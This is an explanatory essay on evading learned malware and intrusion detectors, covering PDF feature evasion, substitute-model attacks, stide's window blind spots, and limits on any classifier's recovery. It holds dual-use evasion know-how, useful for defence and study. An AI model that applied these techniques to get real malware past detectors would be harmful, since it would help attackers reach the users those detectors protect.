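# Feature-space blind spots: when retraining cannot stop evasion, and what changing the features or the algorithm can do

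## What does a learned detector see, and what is evasion?

A learned detector classifies inputs as malicious or benign using a rule that an algorithm has fitted to labelled examples. Mail providers, antivirus companies and network operators run such detectors on attachments, programs and traffic. The rule works only on a list of measurements of each input, called features, so anything the features leave out cannot affect the verdict. An attacker can evade the detector by altering a malicious file until its features resemble those of harmless files. The usual remedy is to collect the altered files and retrain the detector on them, which often works. The kinds of malicious input that a detector classifies as benign are its blind spots, and they can come from sparse training data, from the kind of rule the algorithm can learn, or from the features themselves.

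### From a file to a verdict

Malicious PDFs are a standard test case in this research. A PDF has a header, a body, a cross-reference table and a trailer. The body holds the content as numbered objects, which are sets of keys and values and can refer to one another. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small malicious example with five objects. The first contains the key /OpenAction, which triggers an action when someone opens the file. Here the action runs JavaScript, and a reference points to the script in object five.

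The detector first parses the file, reading the raw bytes to recover the objects and the links between them. If parsing fails, the classifier has no features to use. Files that exploit a flaw in a PDF reader often have a malformed structure, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier tests of several parsers in which each one failed on hundreds of malicious samples.

Next, feature extraction turns the PDF into a list of numbers, which differs greatly between detectors because designers have chosen different features. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) uses counts of how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in the file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies several other schemes. SL2013, a detector based on document structure, has 6,087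 yes-or-no features, one for each of the most common paths through the tree of objects. PDFRate, which is based on content, records such things as file size, author name, creation date, and the positions and counts of certain keywords.

A trained rule then turns the list into a score. The simplest kind is linear: multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and add a constant,

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

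A toy detector scores files on two features, the number of /JavaScript keywords and the number of /Font keywords (all the numbers here are invented). Training gave /JavaScript a weight of +3 and /Font a weight of −0.5, with a constant of −1. A malicious file with one of each keyword scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5.

Last, the detector compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. With the threshold at 0, the toy detector flags the file. Some systems use two thresholds. One is SpamBayes, a spam filter used as a case study in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011). It scores each word of a message, combines the word scores, and labels the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

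Production systems have the same basic structure, with more components. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a separate analyser for each file type, which parses the document, extracts macros (small programs inside office documents), undoes obfuscation and computes features. A neural network scores the result, and a decision engine combines that score with the output of other scanners.

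The formal terms come from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). The *problem space* Z is the set of real objects, here PDF files. The *feature map* φ: Z → X turns a file z into a vector of n numbers, x = φ(z). The *feature space* X is the set of values the map can produce; for the toy detector, these are pairs of counts. Different files can map to the same pair. For example, the toy detector represents two PDFs with one script and one font each as the same point, even if one script checks a form and the other installs malware.

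The *model class* is the set of rules the learning algorithm can choose from. For the toy detector it contains every linear rule on two counts, and training picks one by setting the two weights and the constant. The algorithm cannot choose a rule outside that set, however much data it gets. If the features recorded only whether a file has a script and whether it has a form, no linear rule could flag the files that have exactly one of the two and pass the files that have both or neither. Neural networks have wider model classes, as do support vector machines (another common family of classifiers) with curved boundaries, but they receive the same x.

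### Two kinds of error

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The *detection rate* is the share of malicious inputs the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of benign inputs it flags. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on about 2.6 million files and tested it on files from the following twelve weeks. The classifier reached a detection rate of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%.

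At those rates, a detector on a mail gateway that receives 1,000 malicious and 1,000,000 benign files in a week would catch about 945 of the malicious files, miss 55, and raise 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real. Security researchers use the term base-rate fallacy for the mistake of being reassured by a low false positive rate while forgetting how rare malicious inputs are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a working figure of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that pace, one analyst would need more than 800 hours to clear the gateway's false alarms alone.

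The more files a detector scans, the lower its false-alarm rate must be. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015) estimated that one security company's customers encountered about five previously unseen programs per computer per day. At a rate of 0.1%, that means about five false alarms a day for every 1,000 computers, which a security team could tolerate. But Google put Gmail's volume at more than 300 billion attachments a week. If nearly all of them are harmless, a 0.1% rate would wrongly flag about 300 million a week. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need rates below 0.1%.

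A few benign files can also matter a lot. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 harmless documents with large, complicated macros, most of them from two commercial financial tools. A deployed detector kept flagging them through several versions of its model, although customers considered them mission-critical. Raising the threshold enough to clear them would have let through almost every file, including malware.

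This limits what the defender can do when attackers start to evade detection. Lowering the threshold would catch more altered files, but it would also flag more of the millions of benign ones. Any claim that a detector has recovered from an attack therefore needs both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

### Evasion and what limits it

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a trained detector accepts it but it still does harm. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes evasion as an attack on the deployment stage. In poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training stage, for example by planting samples in the training data, so that the detector learns a bad rule.

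The toy detector is easy to evade. Adding four font entries to the file brings its /Font count to five and lowers the score to 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, below the threshold, without changing the script. Pierazzi and colleagues recount that an earlier attack study on PDF malware exposed the presence of font objects as a critical feature, though a mistaken one. If an attacker stops just below the threshold, a small adjustment by the defender would catch the file again, so Biggio and colleagues model an attacker who lowers the score as far as the constraints allow.

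Those constraints separate evasion from merely rewriting numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues sort them into four kinds. First, the attacker has only certain changes available. Second, the altered object must keep its behaviour, which in practice means passing a set of tests, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Third, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, it must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs. In PDFs, the first constraint mostly rules out deletions, because removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file. Adding one is rather easy, so an attacker can raise keyword counts but can hardly lower them.

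Changes also take effort, which researchers usually represent as a limit on the distance between the original and altered feature vectors. For keyword counts, the distance is the number of keywords added. With the false positive rate at 0.5%, Biggio and colleagues found that 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Their corpus had only 500 malicious and 500 benign files, so the exact number deserves little weight, but it suggests that evasion took little effort. Distance is also only a rough measure of effort. Tong and colleagues point out that inserting many instructions that do nothing changes the features a lot but leaves the malware intact, while deleting a single JavaScript tag changes them very little but may break it.

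### Why a changed vector needs a working file behind it

Much research alters the feature vector x directly instead of editing the file, because optimising over numbers is far simpler. But some vectors correspond to no file. Suppose a detector records whether a file contains a certain object and how large the file is. An attacker altering x can change the first feature from 0 to 1 and reduce the second, but Tong and colleagues observe that adding an object to a real file, and changing nothing else, makes the file bigger. Researchers also can't check that an altered vector still does harm. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) points out that, for Android apps, a feature vector can't be run and an app rebuilt from one may not work.

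This is the inverse feature-mapping problem. The feature map discards information, so it has no inverse that would turn a desired vector back into a file. What the attacker can do is apply a sequence of edits T to the file z and see where it lands. If the aim was to shift the features by δ, the result is generally

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η collects the side effects. Importing a function into a program, say, also requires valid parameters and supporting code, and these have features of their own. They may push the score either way, and the attacker usually cannot compute them in advance.

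Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real file can succeed only if some change to the feature vector, within the limits that real objects impose on features, evades the detector. So if no permitted vector evades the detector, no file will. They also prove that such a change is sufficient if the attacker can realise every permitted change of features exactly, with edits that satisfy all four constraints. Otherwise, an evasive vector may not correspond to any file the attacker can make, so an experiment that only edits vectors may overstate what attackers can do.

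### What the attacker knows, and how defenders respond

According to Biggio and colleagues, an attacker may know some or all of the following about a detector: the training data or part of it, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model with its weights, and the detector's verdicts on inputs the attacker submits. Someone who knows everything can compute g(x) and change the input step by step to lower it. Someone who knows only the features and the type of algorithm can gather similar files, train a substitute detector and attack that instead. In the PDF experiments, attacks using a substitute trained on 100 files labelled with the target's verdicts succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge, so hiding the weights and the training data gave the defender very little protection.

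EvadeML, an attack program that Tong and colleagues used in their experiments, needs only the detector's scores. It randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, runs each variant in an isolated test environment to check whether it is still malicious, and makes further variants from the most promising ones.

The usual response to evasion is to collect the samples that got through, label them, and retrain the detector. Huang and colleagues describe periodic retraining as typical for spam filtering, intrusion detection and virus detection. It has to be frequent because 63% of the malicious documents that Google blocked differed from one day to the next.

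Missed samples do come to light. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of roughly 70 antivirus products flagged when someone first submitted them to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. When the service scanned them again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. Until defenders learn of such files, learned detectors struggle with them as well. A random malicious file from the ordinary test set outscored a random benign one in all but about 1 in 320 pairs; for the initially missed files, the order was wrong in about 1 pair in 22. (The selection criterion was that every product had missed the file, so the set need not consist of deliberate evasions.)

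Defenders can also retrain a detector before an attack happens. Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML against a detector, added the successful variants to the training data, retrained, and repeated until no new variants got through. SL2013 withstood the attack on 16% of 100 held-out malicious files before retraining and on 96% after ten rounds. Hidost, its successor with 961 features, went from 2% to 98%. Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed. SL2013 reached only 62% when the same team retrained it on altered feature vectors instead of working files, but for PDFRate, vectors worked just as well as files.

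These recoveries are impressive, but the attack in the test was the same program that had supplied the training samples. Other attempts have gone badly. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining on adversarial samples drove a PDF detector's false positive rate as high as 85%, which made the detector useless.

If the font-padded files are added to the toy detector's training data, the algorithm may shrink the font weight from −0.5 to −0.1. The padded file then scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, its original score before padding. Retraining works here because the padded files still have a script that most benign files lack, and a linear rule can use that difference. But retraining changes only the weights, not the feature map or the model class, and sometimes that is not enough.

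## What is a blind spot?

Researchers use the term *blind spot* for two different failures. In machine learning, it usually means a region of feature space with hardly any training data, where a detector has little basis for its decisions. In intrusion detection, it means a kind of attack that a detector cannot register at all. Retraining can fill a region that lacks data, but it may not help the detector register such an attack.

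### Two uses of the term

Biggio and colleagues use "blind spot" for a sparsely populated region of feature space that a detector classifies as legitimate. Training selects a rule that makes few errors on the training data. Where there are no data, labeling the region malicious or legitimate adds no errors, so the score there depends on how the rule happens to extend from more populated regions.

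An attacker can exploit such a region, but not reliably, because an attack that lowers the score step by step may find that the score stops falling before the detector accepts the file. In the PDF tests, this often happened with neural networks, whose scores were almost flat far from the boundary. Biggio and colleagues therefore tried a second version of their attack, which also favors files that resemble known benign samples.

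A linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s illustrates the difference between the two versions of the attack. Both altered a 3 until the classifier read it as a 7. The plain version succeeded quickly, but the image still looked very little like a 7, because moving it away from the known 3s was enough to change the result. The version that rewards resemblance to 7s took longer and produced something like a mixture of the two digits.

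In *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) distinguish two routes to evasion, which they call blind-spot and mimicry evasion. (Flash was a format for web animations and games.) In blind-spot evasion, the altered sample lies far from all the training samples, both malicious and benign, and retraining on such samples should make the detector catch them. Retraining is useless against mimicry evasion, because the sample's features are indistinguishable from those of benign files. Retraining did little to improve their own detector, FlashBuster, and they attributed this to mimicry.

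The machine-learning sense also appears in work on images. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) studies classifiers that had already been trained on deliberately altered samples, a defence called adversarial training. Scaling and shifting the pixel values of handwritten digits was enough to produce valid images far from the training data, where the defence was weak.

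In intrusion detection, the term has its own meaning. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, studied a detector that slides a window along the record of a program's actions. They call a detector blind to an event if it reports "completely normal" at every position where the window touches the event. In their case, the cause was the length of the window. More data on normal behaviour would not have helped, because it could only have lengthened the list of things the detector accepts.

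### Three kinds of failure

Neither usage separates a detector that needs a new learning algorithm from one that needs new features. Sorting failures into three kinds, according to what fixes them, helps make that distinction.

A *training gap* is a region of feature space with little training data, where the detector's output is arbitrary. The defender can fix the gap by obtaining samples from the region and retraining the same model class on the same features. The structure-based PDF detector that recovered after retraining in Tong and colleagues' experiments had this kind of failure, at least against the attack they used.

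A *model-class limit* is a failure in which the features contain enough information to separate malicious inputs from benign ones, but no rule in the model class can do so. A different learning algorithm can use that information.

A *feature blind spot* occurs when manipulated malicious inputs and benign inputs have the same or heavily overlapping feature values. The extreme case is a *collision*, in which two inputs of different classes have identical features. No algorithm using only those features can tell the two inputs apart, so the defender has to measure something else.

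### An example with four positions

Suppose a detector records two features, each either 0 or 1. The training data contain 100 benign items, 50 at (0,0) and 50 at (1,1), and 100 malicious items, all at (0,1). A linear rule classifies all 200 correctly by flagging any item whose second value exceeds its first.

Attackers then change their malware so that all of it lands at (1,0). The rule misses every malicious item, and the error rate rises from 0 to 50%. This failure is a training gap, because the training data had no items at (1,0) and so gave no evidence that items there were safe to pass. If the defender retrains on the new malware instead of the old, the rule reverses to flag items whose first value exceeds their second, and it makes no errors.

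Now suppose that the attackers split their malware, with 50 items at (0,1) and 50 at (1,0). To pass both benign positions, a linear rule with weights w₁ and w₂, constant b and a threshold of 0 needs

b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0.

To flag both malicious positions, it needs

w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0.

These contradict each other, so every linear rule gets at least one of the four positions wrong, which is at least 50 of the 200 items, or 25%. Retraining can only change which items the rule gets wrong. The original rule catches half the malware and raises no false alarms. A rule that flags items whose values add up to more than 0.5 catches all the malware but also flags half the benign items.

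A two-level decision tree makes no errors here. It splits on the first value and then on the second, so it can classify each position separately. The features were sufficient, so the earlier failure was a model-class limit.

Finally, suppose that the malware copies the benign positions, with 50 items at (0,0) and 50 at (1,1), so that each position holds 50 benign and 50 malicious items. A classifier must give all the items at a position the same verdict, so it is wrong about half of them. Its error rate is 50%, the same as random guessing, and a bigger model or a million more samples would not lower it. The detection rate always equals the false positive rate, because flagging any share of the malware also flags the same share of the benign items.

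A third feature could help. If it is 1 for all the malware and 0 for all the benign items, even a linear rule can separate them again. This works only as long as attackers can't set this feature to 0 in their malware.

Whether a failure counts as a training gap or a model-class limit can depend on which attacks the detector has to catch at the same time. When all the malware moved to (1,0), retraining worked because the defender discarded the old samples. But the new rule passes everything at (0,1), so the attackers could return to (0,1). If the defender keeps the 100 old malicious samples and adds the 100 new ones, the contradiction above applies again, and the best linear rule misclassifies 50 of 300 items, all benign.

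### Dividing up the error

Real attacks may combine these failures. Maiorca and colleagues give a formula that divides the error an attack adds into two parts. Write E(f) for the error rate of a classifier f on the original data, and Eₐ(f) for its error rate after the attack has altered the malicious items. Let f\* be a classifier with the lowest possible error on the original data, and f′ one with the lowest possible error on the altered data. Then

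Eₐ(f\*) − E(f\*) = [Eₐ(f′) − E(f\*)] + [Eₐ(f\*) − Eₐ(f′)].

The first bracket, the *feature vulnerability*, measures how much the attack has raised the irreducible error, which is the lowest error any classifier can reach on those features. The second, the *learning vulnerability*, is the error that a better choice of classifier would remove. The formula follows from simple algebra, since the two Eₐ(f′) terms cancel. It is useful because it separates the error a defender can remove without new features from the error they cannot.

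Maiorca and colleagues describe the learning vulnerability as the part that retraining can remove. But f′ is the best of all possible classifiers, and a defender who retrains can choose only from one model class. It therefore makes sense to divide the second bracket again. This further division is an addition made here and does not come from their paper. Let h be the deployed rule and h′ the rule in the same model class with the lowest error after the attack. If h had the lowest possible error before the attack, as in the example, it can take the place of f\*, and

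Eₐ(h) − Eₐ(f′) = [Eₐ(h) − Eₐ(h′)] + [Eₐ(h′) − Eₐ(f′)].

The first bracket is now the training gap, and the second is the model-class limit. Neither can be negative, because h′ is at least as good as h and f′ is at least as good as h′.

The table applies this to the three attacks above and to a mixed one, in which 40 malicious items move to (1,0) and 20 move to each of the other positions. The error was zero before each attack.

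| Where the malware goes | Error of the old rule | Best linear rule | Best rule of any kind | Training gap | Model-class limit | Feature vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at (1,0) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50 points | 0 | 0 |
| Half at (0,1), half at (1,0) | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0 | 25 points | 0 |
| Half at (0,0), half at (1,1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50 points |
| 40 at (1,0), 20 at each other position | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |

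In the mixed attack, the old rule catches only the 20 malicious items at (0,1) and misses 80. The best linear rule catches the 40 at (1,0) and misses 60. A tree catches both groups and misses only the 40 that share a position with benign items. Flagging those positions too would add more errors than it removed, because they hold 50 benign items for every 20 malicious ones.

The formula understates feature vulnerability when malware is rare, because it counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. The example doesn't show this problem because it has as many malicious items as benign ones. On the mail gateway described earlier, about one file in a thousand is malicious, so a detector that passed every file would have an error rate of only about 0.1%. The formula would therefore put the feature vulnerability at no more than about 0.1%, even if the malware copied benign features perfectly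 and the detector caught none of it.

Ideal retraining would remove the training gap in the formula, but real retraining has only the samples that defenders have collected. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, so most of a realistic feature space contains no samples. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* argues that, for large and varied image collections, this sparsity makes even ordinary valid images difficult to defend. A defender may be able to repair any one gap without being able to repair them all.

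One way around this is to treat empty regions as malicious from the start. Biggio et al. and Maiorca et al. both suggest rules that draw a tight boundary around the benign data. In the example, a rule that passed only (0,0) and (1,1) would have caught the move to (1,0) before anyone had seen it. A tree can implement that rule, but no linear rule can. With a tight boundary, the attacker has to imitate benign items, which may be impossible if the file must also contain a working exploit. Biggio et al. point out that this approach probably causes more false alarms, because harmless items of a new type also land in empty regions.

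### How stide works

Stide is an intrusion detector built on much the same idea. It came out of research at the University of New Mexico modeled on the immune system, which learns what belongs to the body and treats everything else as foreign. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) describe the method in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*. They monitored programs that run with special privileges, such as mail servers, because an intruder who takes over one may gain control of the whole machine.

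The raw material is the program's system calls, its requests to the operating system to open a file, start a process and so on. The method slides a window of fixed length along the list of calls and stores every distinct sequence it finds. Hofmeyr and colleagues give this example:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

The call mmap makes a file available in memory. A window of three calls fits in five places. The sequence "open, read, mmap" occurs twice, so the database gets four entries. The database for the mail program sendmail, with a window of ten calls, had 1,318 entries.

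To check a new run, stide slides the same window along it and scores each sequence 0 if it is in the database and 1 if it isn't. Stide then adds up the mismatches over, say, the last 20 windows, so that a single mismatch doesn't cause an alarm. Adding up mismatches cannot detect an attack that produced none.

Stide flags whatever it has not seen in training, so gaps in its training data cause false alarms, whereas in other detectors they might cause missed attacks. Hofmeyr and colleagues note that a program that runs out of disk space may take a rare but legitimate path through its error-handling code. They still wanted the detector to flag such a run, because it indicates a problem with the system.

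The method is crude, but it did well for its time. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, by Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, compared several ways of modelling such data. Tan and Maxion cite it for the observation that more complex systems had not outperformed stide by enough to justify their complexity.

### Sequences that a short window misses

Suppose a program produces the runs ABCE and FBCD in normal use, where each letter stands for a system call. With a window of three, stide stores ABC, BCE, FBC and BCD. If an attack then produces ABCD, stide checks ABC and BCD, finds both in its database, and reports nothing. With a window of four, it would check ABCD, which never occurred in normal use, and register a mismatch.

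ABCD is a *minimal foreign sequence*, which means that the whole sequence is new but every shorter piece of it has occurred before. In *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, Li and Das (2004) state the general rule that Stide can detect an attack if and only if Stide's window is at least as long as the shortest minimal foreign sequence in the attack's trace.

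If a window is not in the database, then all or part of it is a minimal foreign sequence, which is therefore no longer than the window. Conversely, a window that contains a foreign sequence cannot be in the database, because that sequence would then have occurred in normal use.

A longer window catches more attacks, but it also raises false alarms on harmless runs that combine familiar calls in a new way. Tan and Maxion's claim that the only drawback of an overlong window is extra computing time would be true if the database contained everything the program normally does. Li and Das point out that this is difficult to verify and that most earlier studies had ignored the resulting false alarms.

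### Why six?

Hofmeyr and colleagues found by experiment that stide's window needed to be at least six calls long to detect every attack in their data, but nobody knew why. Other researchers adopted that length, although one team working with different data found that two calls were enough.

Tan and Maxion first repeated the experiment on the New Mexico data, both with the original measure of similarity and with stide's exact matching, and got the same result. One trace, from an attack called decode, gave no signal with windows shorter than six.

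They then listed the minimal foreign sequences in 11 attack traces from sendmail. Ten traces contained at least one of length two, so even the shortest window would have caught them. The remaining trace, decode 1, had only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. Every shorter piece of it had occurred in normal use. Decode 1 was therefore the only trace in the collection that required a window of six.

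Another possible explanation came from Lee and Xiang, who had measured how uncertain the next call is given the calls before it. They found that the uncertainty drops to very low values once sequences reach six or seven calls. Tan and Maxion computed the same curve for completely random symbols and found a similar drop at six, so the curve provides little information about attacks. They also ran stide on 11 artificial data streams ranging from highly regular to random, with one unknown symbol in each. Stide detected the symbol every time and raised no false alarms, so the regularity of the data did not affect its performance.

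Minimal foreign sequences convincingly explain when stide responds, but it is less clear that stide was responding to the attack. Tan and Maxion say they know of no analysis linking the six-call sequence in decode 1 to the intrusion. The sequence may have been ordinary behaviour missing from the normal data, in which case the celebrated detection was a false alarm. The right window length also cannot be found from normal data alone, because minimal foreign sequences appear only in the traces under test.

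### A second detector on the same windows

Tan and Maxion also compared stide with a Markov detector, which estimates how probable each event is given the events just before it. Stide records only whether a sequence has occurred, while the Markov detector also uses how often it has occurred.

They generated a training stream of one million symbols, 98% of which consisted of the numbers 1 to 8 repeated in order. They then inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into otherwise ordinary test streams. These sequences were built from rare pieces, each making up at most 0.5% of the training data. They ran both detectors with windows of two to fifteen symbols, which gave 112 combinations of window and sequence length. Stide missed the inserted sequence in the 28 combinations where the window was shorter than the sequence, while the Markov detector found it in those cases too.

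Part of what Tan and Maxion call stide's blind region is a model-class limit. The short windows contained enough information to reveal the anomaly, since their contents were rare, but a rule that checks only whether a window has been seen before cannot use that rarity. If harmless runs produce the same short sequences just as often, the failure is a feature blind spot, and a longer window repairs it by changing the features.

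The comparison probably makes the Markov detector look better than it is. Apart from the inserted sequence, the test streams contained only the most common sequences, so there were no rare but harmless events for it to flag by mistake. Real programs produce such events, as in the full-disk example, and the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms they would cause.

Some attacks would escape both detectors, whatever the window length. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to ignore the parameters of system calls, so opening a harmless file and opening the system's password file both appear as "open". They also left out timing, the instructions executed between calls, and interactions with other processes. They wanted to see how well the simplest assumption would work, and they acknowledged that some intrusions might be detectable only from the information they had left out.

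## When can no classifier on the same features recover?

The more the feature values of malicious and benign inputs overlap, the worse the best possible classifier performs, regardless of its type or the amount of training data. This limit on performance takes only a few lines to derive if the attack stays fixed. If the attacker can change each input differently, the limit depends on which inputs the attacker can make look alike and how much effort that takes.

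### The lowest possible error

Suppose that attackers alter all their malware in one particular way, and that a defender tests a detector on equal numbers of altered malicious files and benign files. Let M(x) be the share of the malicious files that have the feature values x, and B(x) the share of the benign files that have them. A classifier must treat all files at x alike. If it flags them, it gets the benign ones wrong, and if it passes them, it gets the malicious ones wrong. The best choice is to go with the larger group, which leaves the smaller group as errors. Over all values of x, the lowest error is therefore

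½ Σ min(M(x), B(x)).

This is the irreducible error, which *BOLT* (2025), a paper on training classifiers, calls the Bayes error rate.

The *total variation distance* measures how far apart the two distributions are:

TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − B(x)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the gap between them. Since M and B each add up to 1, the sum of the minimums is 1 − TV, and

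lowest error = (1 − TV)/2.

In the mixed attack of the four-position example, TV is 0.6, which gives the 20% in the table there.

*Thermodynamics of classifiers* (Hasegawa, 2026) gives a version for unequal class shares, which weights each class's distribution by that class's share. With 1,000 benign files for every malicious one, as on the mail gateway, the classifier with the lowest error flags only feature values that are at least 1,000 times as common in malware as in benign files. A limit on the detection rate and the false positive rate is more useful than a limit on error, because those rates don't depend on how common malware is.

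### The limit at any threshold

TV has a second definition, equivalent to the first: it is the largest gap between M and B on any set of feature values. At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of values. Its detection rate is the share of malware in that set, and its false positive rate is the share of benign files in it. The gap between the two rates cannot exceed the largest gap on any set, so

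detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) derives the same inequality from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. The lemma implies that the share of missed malware plus the false positive rate is at least 1 − TV.

The *ROC curve* plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it summarises all the thresholds in one number, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The earlier EMBER2024 test figure of about 1 wrongly ordered pair in 320 corresponds to an area of about 0.997.

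The inequality puts a ceiling over this curve. The ceiling starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees, and reaches 1 when the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The part of the unit square above it is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area under the curve is at most

1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this bound, which holds for any two distributions. Researchers dispute what the bound implies for detecting AI-written text.

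Suppose an attack reduces TV to 0.1. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector using those features catches more than 1% + 10% = 11% of the malware. The area under the curve is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. The table gives the limits for other values.

| TV | Lowest error, equal class shares | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Largest area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
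| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 21% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 91% | 0.995 |

A detector can catch 90% of malware at 1% false positives only if the TV between the malware and benign feature distributions is at least 0.89, so an overlap of slightly more than 11% rules this out. At a TV of 0.89, the area under the curve can still be 0.994, which looks excellent.

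These are upper limits, and the best detector may fall far short of them, though in some cases it can reach them. Suppose an attack has a TV of 0.1 because 10% of the malware has feature values that benign files never have, 10% of the benign files have values that malware never has, and the remaining 90% of each class is distributed identically. A detector can then reach both limits, with 11% detection at 1% false positives and an area under the ROC curve of 0.595.

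In the other attack, the detector has only one yes-or-no feature, which 55% of the malware and 45% of the benign files have. Flagging every file with the feature gives 45% false positives. To get down to 1%, the detector would have to flag one in 45 of the files with the feature at random, and would catch only 1.2% of the malware. The area drops to 0.55. So TV alone can prove that no detector using these features can meet a target, but not that one can.

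The bound also treats benign files as one population. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that earlier work assumed a single, known distribution for each class. Suppose malware perfectly copies the features of one kind of benign document, which makes up 1% of benign files and resembles none of the others. TV is then 0.99, and a detector can catch all the malware at a 1% false positive rate, but only by flagging every document of that kind. The defender won't accept this if those documents are financial spreadsheets that customers can't work without. Between the malware and that group alone, TV is 0, so the detection rate cannot exceed the group's false positive rate.

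### What retraining can and cannot change

TV depends on the feature map, the benign files and the altered malware, but not on the training procedure. More data helps an algorithm estimate M and B more accurately and get closer to the limit, but doesn't change the limit itself. A larger model can represent more complicated boundaries, but the derivation already covers every possible boundary. Another loss function (the penalty for errors that training minimises) changes which errors the classifier tends to make. Choosing the label at random at each feature value only mixes the two kinds of error.

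Computing new quantities from the old features doesn't help either. A defender might add the ratio of two keyword counts, or pass all the counts through another neural network, but two files with the same counts still have the same ratio and network output. Any set of outputs the detector flags corresponds to a set of original feature values, and the gap between M and B on that set is at most TV. The new quantities may help a simple model class find a good rule, which is useful against a model-class limit but not against a feature blind spot.

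Retraining can still trade missed attacks for false alarms. With TV at 0.1, a defender who wants to catch half the malware must accept a false positive rate of at least 40%. On the mail gateway, that means at least 400,000 false alarms a week to catch 500 malicious files.

Observing more samples can raise TV. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) considers a detector that judges several independent samples from the same source together. Suppose the detector uses the same yes-or-no feature as before, and each sender sends either only malware or only benign files. Given 101 independent files from a sender, the detector can check whether more than half have the feature. This is true for about 84% of the malicious senders and 16% of the benign ones, so TV rises from 0.1 to about 0.69.

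The detector now measures a batch instead of a file, so this isn't retraining on the same features. It also depends heavily on the samples being independent. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* objects that sentences in one document are often correlated, and that a detector may never get many samples. If an attacker sends a hundred copies of one file, the defender gets no more information than from one copy. If TV is exactly 0 for one file, it stays 0 for any number of independent files.

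### When the attacker can choose

So far we have assumed a fixed attack. A real attacker may alter each input differently and pick the change that works best against the current detector. We then have to limit the changes, or every malicious file could become a copy of a benign one. The usual limit is again a distance, called the *budget* ε.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts from the observation that if an attacker can make two examples from different classes indistinguishable, any classifier gets at most one of them right. Many such pairs together give a lower bound on the error. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, showed that in two-class problems an optimal transport cost determines the lowest error under attack. Optimal transport finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another,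 which here means pairing off as much of the two classes as the attacker's budget allows.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) records these pairs in a *conflict graph*. Each labelled example is a point in the graph, and a line joins two examples of different classes if the attacker can turn both into the same input. The graph gives a limit on how well any classifier that receives the raw input can perform. A detector that receives only features faces more conflicts, because two different inputs can have the same features.

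Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, therefore extended the graph to classifiers that use a fixed feature map f. A line joins u and v if the attacker can cause a collision, which means changing u into some ũ and v into some ṽ, each within the budget, such that f(ũ) = f(ṽ).

Let u be malicious and v benign, and let h(z) be the probability with which a classifier calls an input with features z malicious. Write q_u for the chance that the classifier gets u right in the worst case, over every version of u within the budget, and q_v for the same chance with v. If ũ and ṽ have the same features z, then

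q_u ≤ h(z) and q_v ≤ 1 − h(z), so q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

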